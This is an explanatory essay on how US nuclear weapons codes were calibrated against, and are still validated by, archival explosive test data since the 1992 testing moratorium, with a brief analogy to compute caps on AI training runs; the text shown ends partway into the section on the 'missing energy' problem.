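# Past nuclear test data as the basis of weapons simulation, and whether AI developers hold a similar advantage

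## What are nuclear weapons codes, and what did explosive tests measure?

A nuclear weapons code is a computer program that calculates how a nuclear weapon behaves, from the detonation of its chemical explosive to the release of its nuclear energy. The United States held its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have used these codes, along with experiments on parts and materials, to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. They check the codes against the measurements they kept from 1,054 explosive tests.

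Scientists can trust weapons codes only because they can compare them with the results of past explosions. The test ban (the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force, together with national moratoria on testing) therefore favoured the states that had tested most, because they kept data that other states could no longer collect. A rule that caps or forbids AI training runs, usually by the amount of computation, may favour the leading AI developers in the same way. They would keep their strong models and their data, while newcomers could not train models to match.

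People who know the weapons programme have lent some support to the claim about the test ban. Alan Carr, senior historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory, said in *Beyond the blast* (Gibson, 2024) that data from more than 1,000 tests gives the United States a great advantage over almost any other country. In the Defense News article *Experts*, Losey (2025) reported specialists' view that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Carr was discussing weapons effects, which are what a blast does to its surroundings, so much of the data he meant has little bearing on the inside of a warhead. Neither remark shows that the codes would fail without old tests, or that an AI model is much like a test record.

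### A chain of stages

A modern thermonuclear weapon works in stages. In the first, called the primary, a chemical explosive squeezes a core of fissile material, whose atoms can split in a chain reaction. The primary's explosion gives off intense X-rays, and a surrounding case holds them in long enough to compress the second stage, the secondary, which then releases nuclear energy of its own. The yield is the total energy of the explosion, given in tons of TNT equivalent.

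The US National Academies report *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) describes a nuclear weapon as an energy amplifier. Complete fission releases roughly 20 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Each stage has to create the conditions for the next, and the amplification is so large that a small early disturbance can greatly change the yield. Similarly, a sum of money that doubles 29 times instead of 30 ends up half as large. Designers build in margin so that a somewhat weak early stage still drives the next one.

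### What a code calculates

A weapons code simulates this chain forward in time. It divides the weapon into small cells and calculates how the material in each cell moves, how dense it is and how much energy it holds at each small time step. It also tracks the neutrons and X-rays that pass through. Neutrons take especially heavy computation because each has a direction and an energy as well as a position. Direction and energy add three dimensions to the three of position, so the computer has to solve a problem in six dimensions plus time. Physicists must also supply the properties of the materials, such as how a metal's density changes under pressure and how readily its atoms capture or scatter neutrons, which they get from separate experiments and calculations.

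A calculation from first principles would use the basic laws of physics, which are not in doubt, and no test results. The National Academies committee judged in 2023 that a calculation resolving every relevant length and time was out of reach, in large part because of the range of scales involved. The chemical explosive releases energy through reactions between molecules, while fission and fusion take place in atomic nuclei, which are more than 10,000 times smaller. The weapons laboratories told the committee that even the chemical explosive, the first step in a detonation, would take billions to trillions of cells to model predictively. The committee concluded that this was not feasible even on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations a second.

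More computing power would not remove the whole difficulty, because scientists also lack some of the necessary knowledge. They do not know many of the reaction rates inside solid explosives at high pressure, and they have no fully satisfactory model of how metal deforms under sudden, violent compression. Turbulence, the chaotic mixing in fast flows, happens at scales too fine for a code to resolve. Code writers therefore replace the missing detail with simplified models, which contain numbers that theory does not fix and that scientists must set by experiment. The committee contrasted this with a more modest and routine use of codes, in which scientists test various modelling assumptions by comparing the predictions with experiments.

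### What a test could measure

Explosive tests were one source of those experimental results. *How Archival Test Data Contribute to Certification* (Mortensen, Scott and Colgate, 2003) describes how Los Alamos ran a test underground. Engineers fixed the device and its instruments to a tall metal rack, which could weigh 300,000 pounds, and lowered it into a hole typically a few thousand feet deep. Radiation would have destroyed any detector close to the device before the signal peaked, so the detectors for the strongest signals sat at the top of the rack and viewed the device through long pipes. The data had to reach recorders at the surface before the shock wrecked the equipment.

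One set of instruments recorded the burst of gamma rays over time, which showed how quickly the chain reaction grew. The laboratories took this measurement on every test, starting with the first. A pinhole camera formed an image from the neutrons, showing the shape of the region that produced them. After the shot, radiochemists could spend weeks drilling into the debris, taking samples and counting isotopes to calculate how much fission had occurred. The laboratories could also infer the yield from the shock in the ground.

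These measurements gave much more than a pass or fail result, and Mortensen and colleagues stress how rich the physics was. Merri Wood-Schultz, lead designer for six tests, told Grant (2021), in *Bridging Divider*, that the instruments gave designers "a peek inside". But each instrument's view was limited. The gamma-ray curve showed the timing of the reaction but not its location, while the neutron image showed the location but combined neutrons that had left at different moments. A code calculates density, temperature and motion at every point and instant, which is far more than any instrument recorded.

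*Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) explains that a nuclear weapon is "optically thick", which means that information from the inside does not easily reach instruments outside. An observer of the Sun sees its surface and not its core for the same reason. Scientists could infer the yield and some other gross features, but they never measured even the yield directly. Tests rarely revealed the details needed to explain why a device had worked as it did, so designers had to reconstruct those from simulations and non-nuclear experiments. George Miller, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has a stake in the matter because he helped to draw up the programme that replaced testing and was answering a call to resume it. However, his point about hidden interiors does not depend on that dispute, and the Los Alamos account of the instruments supports it.

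The record also has gaps because tests were expensive and few. According to Miller, the United States never tested its weapons in statistically meaningful numbers, either for any one design or across the range of conditions they might meet, and it almost never tested a stockpiled weapon in anything like the way it was meant to be used. Designers also competed for room on the rack. "We couldn't put everything on every shot," Wood-Schultz told Grant.

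Non-nuclear experiments provided some of the data. Before a nuclear test, the laboratories imploded mock primaries with a harmless metal in place of the fissile material, and took X-ray-like images of the metal as it moved. Mortensen and colleagues count hundreds to thousands of such experiments, and the work continued after 1992. The experiments can show the implosion in more detail than a nuclear test could, but they stop before the chain reaction begins.

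### Integral measurements, calibration and validation

Yield is an integral measurement, which means it captures the overall outcome of a process without showing which step produced it. A winter heating bill, for example, gives the total heat a house lost but not how much went through the roof and how much through the windows.

Now suppose the owner writes a program to predict the bill. The program contains one number for the roof and one for the windows, and the owner is unsure of both. Calibration means adjusting numbers like these until the output matches a measured result, here last winter's bill. Validation means checking the output against measurements to judge how far to trust the program for a given use. For example, the owner might leave the numbers alone, run the program for five other winters or for the house next door, and compare its predictions with the actual bills.

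A calibrated program can produce the right total from the wrong parts. Suppose a house loses 60 units of heat through the roof and 40 through the windows, but the owner has set the program to 80 and 20. Both pairs add up to 100, so the program matches the heating bill and will keep matching it as long as the house stays the same. If the owner then fits new windows that halve the heat lost through them, the true total falls to 80, but the program predicts 90. A weapons code can likewise calculate the correct yield with too much energy at one stage and too little at another.

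This is also why a match with an old test can be stronger or weaker evidence than it seems. According to Gibson, after 1992 scientists simulated past explosions and regarded the models as validated if the simulations were similar to the test results. Such a match is strong evidence if nobody tuned the code to that particular test, and much weaker evidence if somebody did. How far the laboratories tuned their codes to each test is therefore central to the claim that the codes depend on the test record.

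### From Trinity to the test ban

The United States carried out its first nuclear test, Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Testing stopped from 1958 to 1961 under a moratorium, moved underground for good after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and from 1976 stayed at or below 150 kilotons by agreement with the Soviet Union (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States Nuclear Tests*, 2015). Los Alamos fired the last US test, Divider, on 23 September 1992. President George H. W. Bush then signed a law that imposed a nine-month moratorium. "Most of us thought the moratorium would last a year," Wendee Brunish, who worked on keeping radiation underground, told Grant.

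President Bill Clinton extended the testing moratorium in July 1993 and asked for other ways to maintain confidence in the weapons. According to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016), Victor Reis, then the assistant secretary of energy for defence programmes, led a small team from the three weapons laboratories that proposed stockpile stewardship, which has maintained US warheads without explosive tests ever since. Confidence in the weapons would rest on validated simulations instead of explosive tests. The team expected the programme to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as testing had. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. When the Senate considered it in October 1999, the former officials Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch wrote that nobody had yet made the scientific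 case for keeping the stockpile sound over the long term without tests, and the Senate rejected the treaty.

The treaty is still not in force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it by September 2026, but it takes effect only when 44 particular states have all ratified it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, nine of those states have not. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

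In practice, national moratoria hold back nuclear testing, and these have come under strain. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan for explosive testing, and eleven months later the United States had not resumed it. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. It quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who warned in August 2026 that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race.

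### Why the totals differ

Writers give the number of US tests as 1,030, 1,054 or 1,149, and all three figures go back to the same official list. The 1,030 figure comes from an early edition, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (1994), published just after the department declassified a batch of previously unannounced tests. The Arms Control Association explains that later editions reached 1,054 by adding 24 tests conducted jointly with Britain.

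The U.S. Department of Energy's 2015 edition divides that total differently, into 1,026 US tests and 28 joint tests with Britain. The four extra joint tests date from 1963, for which the older count lists 47 US tests and the newer one lists 43 US tests and four joint ones.

The United States conducted 1,054 tests but set off 1,149 explosions, because 63 of the tests involved more than one device detonated almost simultaneously. A US–Soviet treaty of 1974 treats explosions within two kilometres and a tenth of a second of each other as a single test. Gibson blurs the distinction in Los Alamos's own magazine by referring to "1,149 nuclear tests". None of these totals includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By either count, the United States tested more than any other state. The Soviet Union comes second, with 715 tests.

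The U.S. Department of Energy classes 890 of these 1,149 explosions as weapons-related. Another 100 examined the effects of a blast on things such as military equipment, 88 were safety experiments, many of which gave little or no yield, and 36 belonged to a programme on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. The list gives only the main purpose of each explosion, so some of the others may also have produced useful data, but 890 is a better guide than 1,149 to how much of the record bears on weapon design.

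## Why did the codes need test results to give right answers?

During the testing era, weapon designers at Los Alamos knew that their codes gave wrong answers about both the performance and the safety of weapons. To make predictions, they corrected their calculations with scaling factors, which were numbers taken from the results of earlier nuclear tests. If a code had overstated the yield of the last few devices of one type, the designers reduced the next calculated yield for that type by the same proportion.

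Miller, who joined a design division at Livermore in 1972, recalls that designers there also had to calibrate a simulation extensively to an individual test before it gave them some ability to extrapolate to other conditions. Because the laboratories tuned their codes to particular tests, a match with one of those tests proves little about the physics.

### The cycle of design and test

Designers first ran the code on a proposed device, applied the scaling factors from the most closely related devices, and used the results to settle the design and estimate its yield and margin. Experiments with mock primaries and a series of nuclear tests followed over several years.

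Before each nuclear test, physicists also used the code to predict what the instruments would record. In the 1980s they recorded most signals on oscilloscopes, which could follow a pulse lasting billionths of a second only over a narrow range of strengths. So they set some oscilloscopes for the predicted current, some for half of it and some for double. If the prediction was wrong by more than a factor of about two, they got no useful data with which to correct the code.

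After the test, the designers compared the calculation with the measurements. Mortensen and colleagues list a dozen typical questions, including how much time passed between the firing of the primary and the secondary, and whether the debris indicated the same yield as the ground shock. Where the calculation disagreed with the measurements, the designers adjusted it. They then used the adjusted code to calculate a design close to the one they had just tested, and repeated the process. According to Mortensen and colleagues, past tests gave the laboratory a basis for evaluating untested devices, and possibly for certifying them (formally vouching that they would work), if those devices were "near the configuration of the tested devices".

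The anthropologist McNamara (2002) found in her fieldwork at Los Alamos, described in *Representing Time*, that towards the end of the Cold War one round of the cycle could take from six months to five years. Answering a single question about a weapon could take several rounds, so the laboratory ran many at once. In the early 1980s the United States carried out about 15 tests a year, at roughly $30 million to $40 million each.

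### What the designers adjusted

Some numbers in a weapons code describe real properties of materials. Scientists obtain these separately, but they may still choose the values that best fit nuclear test results. Other numbers, which designers call knobs, don't describe real properties. The National Academies' *Glossary* to a 2009 review of how the laboratories assess warheads defines a knob as an "ad hoc normalization to integral data" with "no firm physics" in it. Designers adjust knobs to bring the code's output closer to the measured result.

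The reviewers at the National Academies added that, as good practice, a knob should keep the same value across a whole baseline set of tests. They also warned that the more a simulation depends on knobs, the less able it is to model similar data.

The rule keeps some tests available for checking the code. Suppose designers have ten tests and one knob. If they set the knob by one test and then leave it alone, they can check the setting against the other nine. If they reset the knob for every test, the code will match all ten, and they will have no test left to expose a mistake.

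### Why the codes went wrong

The codes needed test results partly because they could not fully represent a weapon's shape. According to a 2023 National Academies committee, early codes treated weapons as one- or two-dimensional because computers were too slow and had too little memory for three dimensions. A one-dimensional code can describe a perfect sphere, in which conditions depend only on the distance from the centre. A two-dimensional code can describe an object that is symmetrical about an axis, such as a vase made on a potter's wheel, because one slice through the middle represents the whole. Real weapons have engineering features that break this symmetry. A two-dimensional code has to leave out a part that sits on only one side or treat it as a ring running all the way round. Instabilities during the implosion can also make it asymmetrical.

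Adding the missing dimension takes much more computation. With 1,000 cells in each direction, a one-dimensional calculation has 1,000 cells, a two-dimensional one has a million and a three-dimensional one has a billion.

Coarse resolution caused errors even in the dimensions that a code did include. A code stores one density and one temperature for each cell, so it averages out anything smaller than a cell. Shock waves, which are abrupt jumps in pressure and density, are too narrow to calculate directly, so code writers approximate them in a way that keeps the large-scale motion roughly right but ignores what happens inside the jump. Smaller cells reduce the error, but halving their width in three dimensions makes eight times as many cells. The time steps usually have to be halved too, so the work grows about sixteenfold.

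The codes left out some of the physics and only roughly approximated other parts. *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), a National Research Council report, attributes the approximations to gaps in knowledge and the amount of computing required. One example is boosting, in which fusion fuel in a weapon's primary heats up, burns and gives off neutrons that greatly increase the rate of fission. Code developers told the report's committee that, two decades after the last test, they still had no robust way to predict boosting, or the flow of energy through a weapon, without calibrating to experiments for each problem. Energy flow had troubled them since the 1960s, when calculations began to suggest that real tests violated the law of conservation of energy.

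Designers also lacked good data on materials. The equation of state, which gives a material's density and energy at each pressure and temperature, has to cover conditions that only a nuclear explosion could produce. Plutonium is especially difficult because its crystal structure changes repeatedly as it heats up. The 2023 committee noted that the rate of fission, and so the weapon's output, is very sensitive to these properties.

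These faults made one another worse. Miller, Brown and Alonso explained in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987) that the processes in a nuclear explosion are so tightly coupled that errors in the early ones make each later step less accurate. If four successive steps each came out 5 per cent too strong and the errors multiplied, the final result would be about 22 per cent too high. Miller and his co-authors held senior posts at Livermore and were arguing to Congress against tighter limits on testing, which gave them a reason to dwell on the codes' failings. But Miller described the old codes in much the same way in 2025, when he was arguing against a return to testing.

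It would help to know which of these causes mattered most, because a knob deals with only some of them. Laboratory staff showed the National Academies committee in 2013 how one code's calculation of an implosion changed when they varied the numbers inside a model, swapped the model for another, or altered the numerical method, for instance by using a finer mesh of cells. All of these changes had a significant effect, but in this calculation the numbers inside the model mattered less than the choice of model or method. Turning a knob changes only a number, so it can hide the effect of a wrong model or a coarse mesh on the final answer without correcting either.

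### Two families of designs

An invented example shows what a scaling factor can do and where it fails. Designers have three similar devices, A1, A2 and A3, and later turn to a different type, B1. Yields are in arbitrary units.

| Device | Code result | Test result | Code result × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| A2 | 120 | 96 | 96 |
| A3 | 140 | 112 | 112 |
| B1 | 100 | 60 | 80 |

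The designers test A1 and measure a yield of 80, but the code gave 100, so they adopt a correction factor of 0.8. Before they test A2, they multiply the code's 120 by 0.8 and predict 96. The test gives 96. They predict 112 for A3 in the same way, and the test gives 112. The factor has now passed two checks, and they fixed it before seeing either result, so they would have good reason to trust it for A4.

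The designers then calculate B1. The code gives 100, as it did for A1, and the factor of 0.8 reduces this to 80. The test gives 60, so the prediction was too high by a third. Nothing in the code's output could have revealed the error, and neither could further work on the three results from family A, because those results only show how the code errs on devices of that type. The designers now need a factor of 0.6 for family B, and with only one test they cannot tell whether it will hold for B2.

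In real design families, Miller writes, designers often needed different calibrations for different tests. If the test of A3 in the example had given 98 instead of 112, the factors would be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. For A4 a designer might use 0.7, or guess that the factor is falling and use 0.6, or decide that something peculiar to A3 had lowered its yield and go back to 0.8. To choose among these, the designer needs some idea of why the factor changed, which the table doesn't show.

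This is why people in the programme put so much weight on experience. When the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, reported on their interviews at Los Alamos and Livermore in 1995, they wrote that designers insisted codes did not remove the need for human judgement. They put the number of fully experienced US designers at no more than a few dozen. Mortensen and colleagues describe the same dependence on judgement from inside Los Alamos. To certify a device, designers simulated a set of relevant past tests. Ideally the simulations reproduced every measurement. Where they did not, designers made what Mortensen and colleagues call subjective judgements about whether a calculation was still valid, and then had to convince their peers.

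### When two errors cancel

A code can be wrong about the physics and still need only one correction factor for a whole family. Suppose the yield depends on an early step and a late step. In A1, the early step really produces 60 units, and the late step increases this by a third, to 80. The code calculates 100 units for the early step and leaves out the late increase, so its answer is 100.

The early error pushes the answer up and the late error pushes it down. In family A they partly cancel, leaving a 25 per cent excess that is the same for every member, so a factor of 0.8 removes it. In B1 the late step adds nothing, so the yield is the 60 units that the early step produces. The code still gives 100, and with no late error to offset it, the early error appears in full.

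The errors could even cancel completely, as they did with the heating bill, and the code would then match the test without a scaling factor.

Cancelling errors also make a code hard to improve. Suppose better experiments let physicists correct the early step, so that the code now gives 60 units for that step. For A1 the corrected code gives a final yield of 60, when the test gave 80. The old code with its scaling factor matched the test exactly, so a designer with a deadline would have good reason to keep it, even though the new code has better physics and its result is only a quarter too low.

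Something like this may have happened at the weapons laboratories. The 2013 National Academies committee learned that replacing an older equation of state with a more modern one had made results less accurate. The older version may have been offsetting an error elsewhere in the code, but the committee did not make that diagnosis, and the new equation of state may simply have been at fault. The staff re-examined the equation of state in light of very recent results, and the committee thought an improvement to the code was very likely.

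Designers had some protection against cancelling errors because tests measured more than yield. If the instruments had also recorded the early step's output in A1, the designers would have seen 60 where the code gave 100. A code that matches the growth of the chain reaction, the timing of the stages and the yield has fewer ways to be wrong than one that matches the yield alone. But the protection was incomplete. Miller and colleagues told Congress that much of the information from older experiments was "crude integral data" of limited use.

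### How far a calibration reached

The 2023 National Academies committee concluded that methods calibrated on underground tests are "not predictive outside the range of the data." It added that people in the field think such methods may be invalid after a weapon's design or manufacturing changes, or even as it ages. In the invented example, A1 to A3 mark out the range and B1 lies outside it.

Ten years earlier, the National Research Council committee had written, in apparent contradiction, that calibrated codes could predict the performance of devices they had not been calibrated on. The two findings are consistent if those devices resembled ones the laboratories had already tested. The factor from A1 correctly predicted A2 and A3, which were new devices at the time, and failed only when the designers applied it to another family.

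Within the range, such a code was very useful for small changes. In the table, the code gives 100 for A1 and 120 for A2, an increase of a fifth. The tests give 80 and 96, also an increase of a fifth. Both of the code's yields are too high by the same proportion, so the error cancels when they are compared. Designers could therefore compare a tested device with a slightly altered version, perhaps one with a somewhat higher or lower yield, and put some trust in the difference.

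Designers could treat some faults in deployed weapons in a similar way. Miller and colleagues describe corrosion inside the W58, a warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, that raised concern its yield would drop. The designers corrected the fault without a new test, relying on computer calculations and on nuclear test experience with a similar problem in another weapon. According to the same report, the laboratories fixed most problems in the stockpile without a nuclear test to certify the change.

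First tests of new devices also usually went as Livermore predicted, and some people took this as proof that the weapons were reliable. Miller and colleagues thought this inference was misleading because most new designs used established technology, designers with long test experience made or reviewed the predictions, and first attempts had generous margins. Performance sometimes fell short later, when designers trimmed the margins to suit a particular weapon or tested it under extreme conditions.

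In 1974 Miller joined a Livermore team working on a design with new concepts, for which the design tools did not yet exist, and the device did not perform as expected. He then took over the group, which developed, built and successfully tested a completely different design at nearly full yield in about four months. While testing continued, designers who went too far beyond their data learned this from the next test and could try something else.

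After the United States and the Soviet Union limited their tests to 150 kilotons, no test could show the full yield of a larger warhead, so the laboratories routinely had to certify those yields with their codes.

It was hard to know in advance which changes were small. For the W80, a warhead for air-launched cruise missiles, the change was in temperature. The designers had already done successful nuclear tests, extensive computer modelling, and non-nuclear experiments that included the lowest temperature the weapon had to withstand. When the warhead was ready for deployment, they ran a final nuclear test at that temperature. The primary gave only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to ignite the secondary. They modified the design, and a second cold test succeeded. In 1987 Miller and colleagues wrote that they still could not simulate the failure from first principles.

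A scaling factor would not have helped with the W80, because it only corrects an error that stays in proportion, such as a steady excess of 25 per cent. The W80 had crossed a threshold below which one stage no longer sets off the next. The right factor might be 0.8 on one side of a threshold and close to zero a short distance away on the other. Designers cannot find the threshold by extrapolating from a factor they measured far from it.

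Two other warheads had lower yields than predicted, although nobody had meant to change anything important. They were the remanufactured W68, for the Poseidon submarine missile, and the W84, for a ground-launched cruise missile. Experienced designers had predicted the yields from the production specifications, and they could not explain the shortfalls even after accounting for the minor differences they knew of between the development and production devices. The three cases show that a change could look minor to experts and still take a weapon outside the range in which their predictions held. They do not show how often a calibrated code misled its users, since there are only three and Miller and colleagues chose them to argue for testing.

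According to the 2023 committee, tests and other experiments explored only some small parts of the range of conditions that matter, and scientists still do not understand well where their models begin to fail. After September 1992 the designers got no new nuclear test results, but the warheads kept changing as parts aged and the laboratories replaced some of them with parts made from different materials. The National Research Council committee saw no guarantee that calibrations from the original designs would apply to the aged or refurbished weapons.

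## How are old tests used now that testing has stopped?

When testing stopped, the weapons laboratories could no longer check a design by exploding it. Ernest Moniz, then the US energy secretary, described what they do instead in Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015). They divide the explosion into its main processes, measure each one in laboratory experiments, and use the measurements to check how the code calculates that process. They then combine the processes in a simulation of the whole explosion and compare the result with past nuclear tests.

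The old tests are used in the last step because they are the only measurements of a complete explosion. Nobody can repeat them, so an error in the record remains until someone rechecks the original films and tapes, many of which have begun to decay.

### Films of atmospheric tests

The United States conducted 210 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1962 and recorded them on about 10,000 films. Murray (2017), in *Summary of the Atmospheric Test Data (Film Scanning and Re-Analysis) Project*, explains that the organic material in the films lasts 100 years at most. Many films showed signs of decay, and a few were beyond recovery. Copying them onto new film would alter the images unpredictably, so a team at Livermore scans the originals digitally. The team scans each film twice, once for the dark areas and once for the light ones, because one pass cannot capture the full range of shades. By 2017,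 according to Scientific American's *Blasts from the Past*, the team had located about 6,500 films, scanned about 4,500 and reanalysed between 400 and 500.

Greg Spriggs, the physicist who leads the project, came to it after a weapons-effects code he was writing around 2007 gave results that disagreed with figures published in the 1950s and 1960s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL releases newly declassified test videos* reports that he traced the disagreement to the old measurements, some of which were wrong by 20 to 30 per cent. Analysts at the time had projected each frame onto a grid and judged the size of the fireball by eye before the projector's heat began to melt the film.

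The team now uses software to analyse the scans frame by frame and estimate the yield in several ways. A nuclear fireball in air gives off two pulses of light. The shock wave heats the surrounding air until it turns opaque and hides the hot gas inside, and the light returns when the air cools and clears. The time from the explosion to the darkest moment between the pulses depends on the yield. The growth of the fireball and the speed and height of the rising cloud also depend on it. Some films allow four or five such measurements, and Spriggs trusts the yield when the estimates agree. Murray expected the project to cut the uncertainty in some yields by up to a factor of ten, though the team had reanalysed only a small part of the collection when he wrote.

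Spriggs's experience shows that when a code disagrees with an old test, either could be wrong. Correcting the data to match the code would have been circular reasoning, so Spriggs went back to the films. The opposite mistake is to trust a bad measurement. If the code correctly calculated a device's yield as 80 units but analysts had recorded 100, designers would adopt a scaling factor of 1.25. Their predictions for similar devices would then be 25% too high.

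Murray says the project's ultimate goal is to check codes for both weapon performance and weapons effects. The films help more with effects, because they show the shock wave, fireball and cloud directly. For performance, they mainly supply a more accurate yield, which is an integral measurement, and only for devices fired before 1963. Those devices predate the "modern" US weapon systems, which Miller dates from the late 1960s.

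### Underground measurements

*Importance of Legacy Data to National Security* (Young, 2019) reports that the US carried out more than 800 underground tests and that the laboratories recorded about three quarters of them on analogue equipment. Young, a geophysicist at Sandia National Laboratories, found old test data on tapes, floppy disks and home-burnt CDs in boxes, cabinets and bunkers. These media were decaying faster than paper, and in some cases no paper records existed.

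In *Constraining Physics Models with Complementary PINEX and NUEX Data*, Clayton, deYoung and colleagues describe what it takes to make such measurements usable. PINEX is the pinhole camera that formed an image from a device's neutrons, and NUEX recorded when the neutrons arrived. In 2022 the team gathered data from 23 underground tests conducted over a few decades. They reasoned that the instruments on any one test had recorded the same event, so their measurements had to be consistent with each other.

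Earlier analysts had already corrected the images for distortion, but nobody had measured the size of the neutron-producing region in the same way across all the tests. The team hoped to process the images as a batch, but had to align each one by hand, remove stray light left by the calibration lamps, and estimate and subtract the background. To calculate a volume from a flat image, they assumed that the region was symmetrical about an axis. They took the timing from old oscilloscope traces. Finding each test's yield, weapon type and cable corrections was, they write, "a surprisingly tedious task".

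The result was a single set of sizes, times and yields for tests that analysts had previously handled separately. The project's public summary mentions no old figure that was overturned in the first year. The team found that departures from symmetry and their method of subtracting the background needed more study, because either could affect the measured size. This is useful for checking a code, because a designer whose simulation gives a region 5 per cent larger than the image shows needs to know whether the image is accurate to within 2 per cent or 10.

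Sandia has also been recovering recordings of ground motion from underground tests. *Digitization and recovery of historical U.S. nuclear test seismic data* (2025) reports 1,297 newly digitised recordings from 20 tests between 1966 and 1972, taken from an archive of several hundred magnetic tapes. Recordings made at distant stations are more useful for detecting other countries' tests than for checking a warhead code.

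### One code against many tests

Designers used to recalibrate their codes from one test to the next. Miller reports that the laboratories now check a code against every test in a broad category of warheads at once, often with little recalibration. He writes that the programme is moving quickly from matching the test history of a single warhead design to matching whole categories, such as all the devices that used insensitive high explosive, which is hard to set off by accident. He adds that the laboratories can now explain many old anomalies and have removed significant adjustments from the codes.

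Matching a whole category of tests with one setting of the code's knobs is harder than matching each test separately. Suppose a category contains 40 tests with three useful measurements each, and the code has four knobs. If designers reset the knobs for every test, they have 160 adjustable values with which to match 120 results, so a good match proves almost nothing. If they keep one setting for the whole category, four values have to account for all 120 results. Four is a realistic number: *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 review of how the laboratories assess warheads, reported that the laboratories used four knobs where they lacked a detailed understanding of the physics. (QMU stands for quantification of margins and uncertainties, the method under review.) The reviewers called these four knobs, taken together, the largest gap in scientific understanding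 of the nuclear explosion.

Faster computers made much of the improvement possible. In 1993 the programme's planners estimated that they needed machines 10,000 times faster than the best then available. According to Reis and colleagues, they gave themselves ten years, because the few remaining experts with underground testing experience would soon retire. A Department of Energy (2015) brochure dates the first computer of the required speed to 2005. Miller estimates that computers have become ten million times faster over the past thirty years. If the laboratories had used all of that gain to refine a three-dimensional code, they could have made its cells about 56 times narrower, because the work grows with the fourth power of the refinement. In practice they also used it to move from two dimensions to three and to include physics that older machines could not handle.

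Miller also admits that no single way of simulating weapons can yet account for the whole test record. In the invented example of families A and B, a code with one approach for both would have to give 80 for A1 and 60 for B1 without the user specifying the family. The laboratories can now do something like this within a broad category but not across the whole record. Some of the physics that distinguishes the categories must therefore still be missing or only approximate, and designers have to decide which approach to use for a device that falls between two categories.

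Miller gives no figures for how closely the codes match the tests, and he says most of the programme's successes remain classified. Better codes also can't remove the problem that the people improving them know how every old test came out. They can leave some tests out of the tuning and use them as a check, but if they keep only the model changes that improve the match with those tests, the check gradually becomes part of the tuning.

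### Experiments on one process at a time

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because scientists can run new ones. *Code Validation Experiments* (Fishbine, 2002) describes a tabletop example at Los Alamos. Robert Benjamin's team sent a shock wave through air at about 400 metres per second into a thin column of heavy gas. The shock distorted the column into swirls that eventually mixed with the air. The team added a fine fog to the gas and photographed it with sheets of laser light to measure its density and speed. Cindy Zoldi, then a graduate student, simulated the experiment with a code called RAGE.

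The simulation's peak speeds were about twice the measured ones, and it took two years to reconcile them. Zoldi got a better match when she assumed that the boundary between the gas and the air was more blurred than first measured, and new measurements confirmed that it was. The experimenters put fog in the air as well as in the heavy gas and bought a sharper camera. They also realised that their comparison of the speeds had wrongly ignored a drift of the whole column. After these changes the peak speeds agreed to within 10 to 15 per cent. The code still could not reproduce the smallest ripples, which lead to turbulence.

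The corrections that Fishbine describes were all to the starting conditions, the measurements and the method of comparison, not to the physics in the code. The team could find these faults because they could measure the boundary again. Designers can reread the traces from a 1975 underground test, but they cannot go back and measure a starting condition that was missed at the time. Fishbine also points out that this small experiment used different materials from a weapon, at temperatures and pressures far below those of a nuclear explosion. He concludes that full validation of a weapons code also needs data from nuclear tests.

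Other experiments come closer to the real conditions. At Los Alamos, the DARHT machine takes X-ray images of full-scale mock primaries as they implode. In Nevada, the laboratories run subcritical experiments, which use explosives to compress real plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. They carried out the first in 1997. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States ran experiments that barely reached a chain reaction and released no more energy than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Miller thinks those moratorium experiments cost too much for the data they give, and that subcritical experiments with good instruments matter significantly more.

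The National Ignition Facility at Livermore uses lasers to compress capsules of fusion fuel about two millimetres across. It reaches temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion, and scientists measure how materials behave under these conditions. The codes available when the laboratory planned the facility suggested that it could achieve ignition, in which fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to keep it burning, but it did not do so until December 2022. The facility also lets scientists check, without a nuclear test, whether ageing or a small engineering change affects a weapon.

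The old tests provide little direct evidence about ageing, because the United States never tested its current warheads at their current age. The laboratories worried most about plutonium, which is damaged by its own radioactivity. Many experts expected helium from the decay to collect into voids that would weaken the metal. Reis and colleagues report that the laboratories compared old plutonium from the stockpile with artificially aged samples. The laboratories found helium bubbles but no such voids, and other properties changed smoothly with age. In 2006 they estimated that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last 85 years or more, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes as double the previous estimates. Reis and colleagues cautioned in 2016 that the laboratories still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives compress it as they do in a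 weapon.

### The energy balance problem

The best-known success of stockpile stewardship began with a conflict between codes and tests. In the 1960s Livermore wrote its first two-dimensional codes that calculated the flow of matter and radiation together. For decades afterwards, when designers simulated tests with such codes, the tests seemed to violate conservation of energy, a problem Miller calls the mystery of the "missing energy". Since energy cannot vanish, either the codes or people's interpretation of the measurements had to be wrong.

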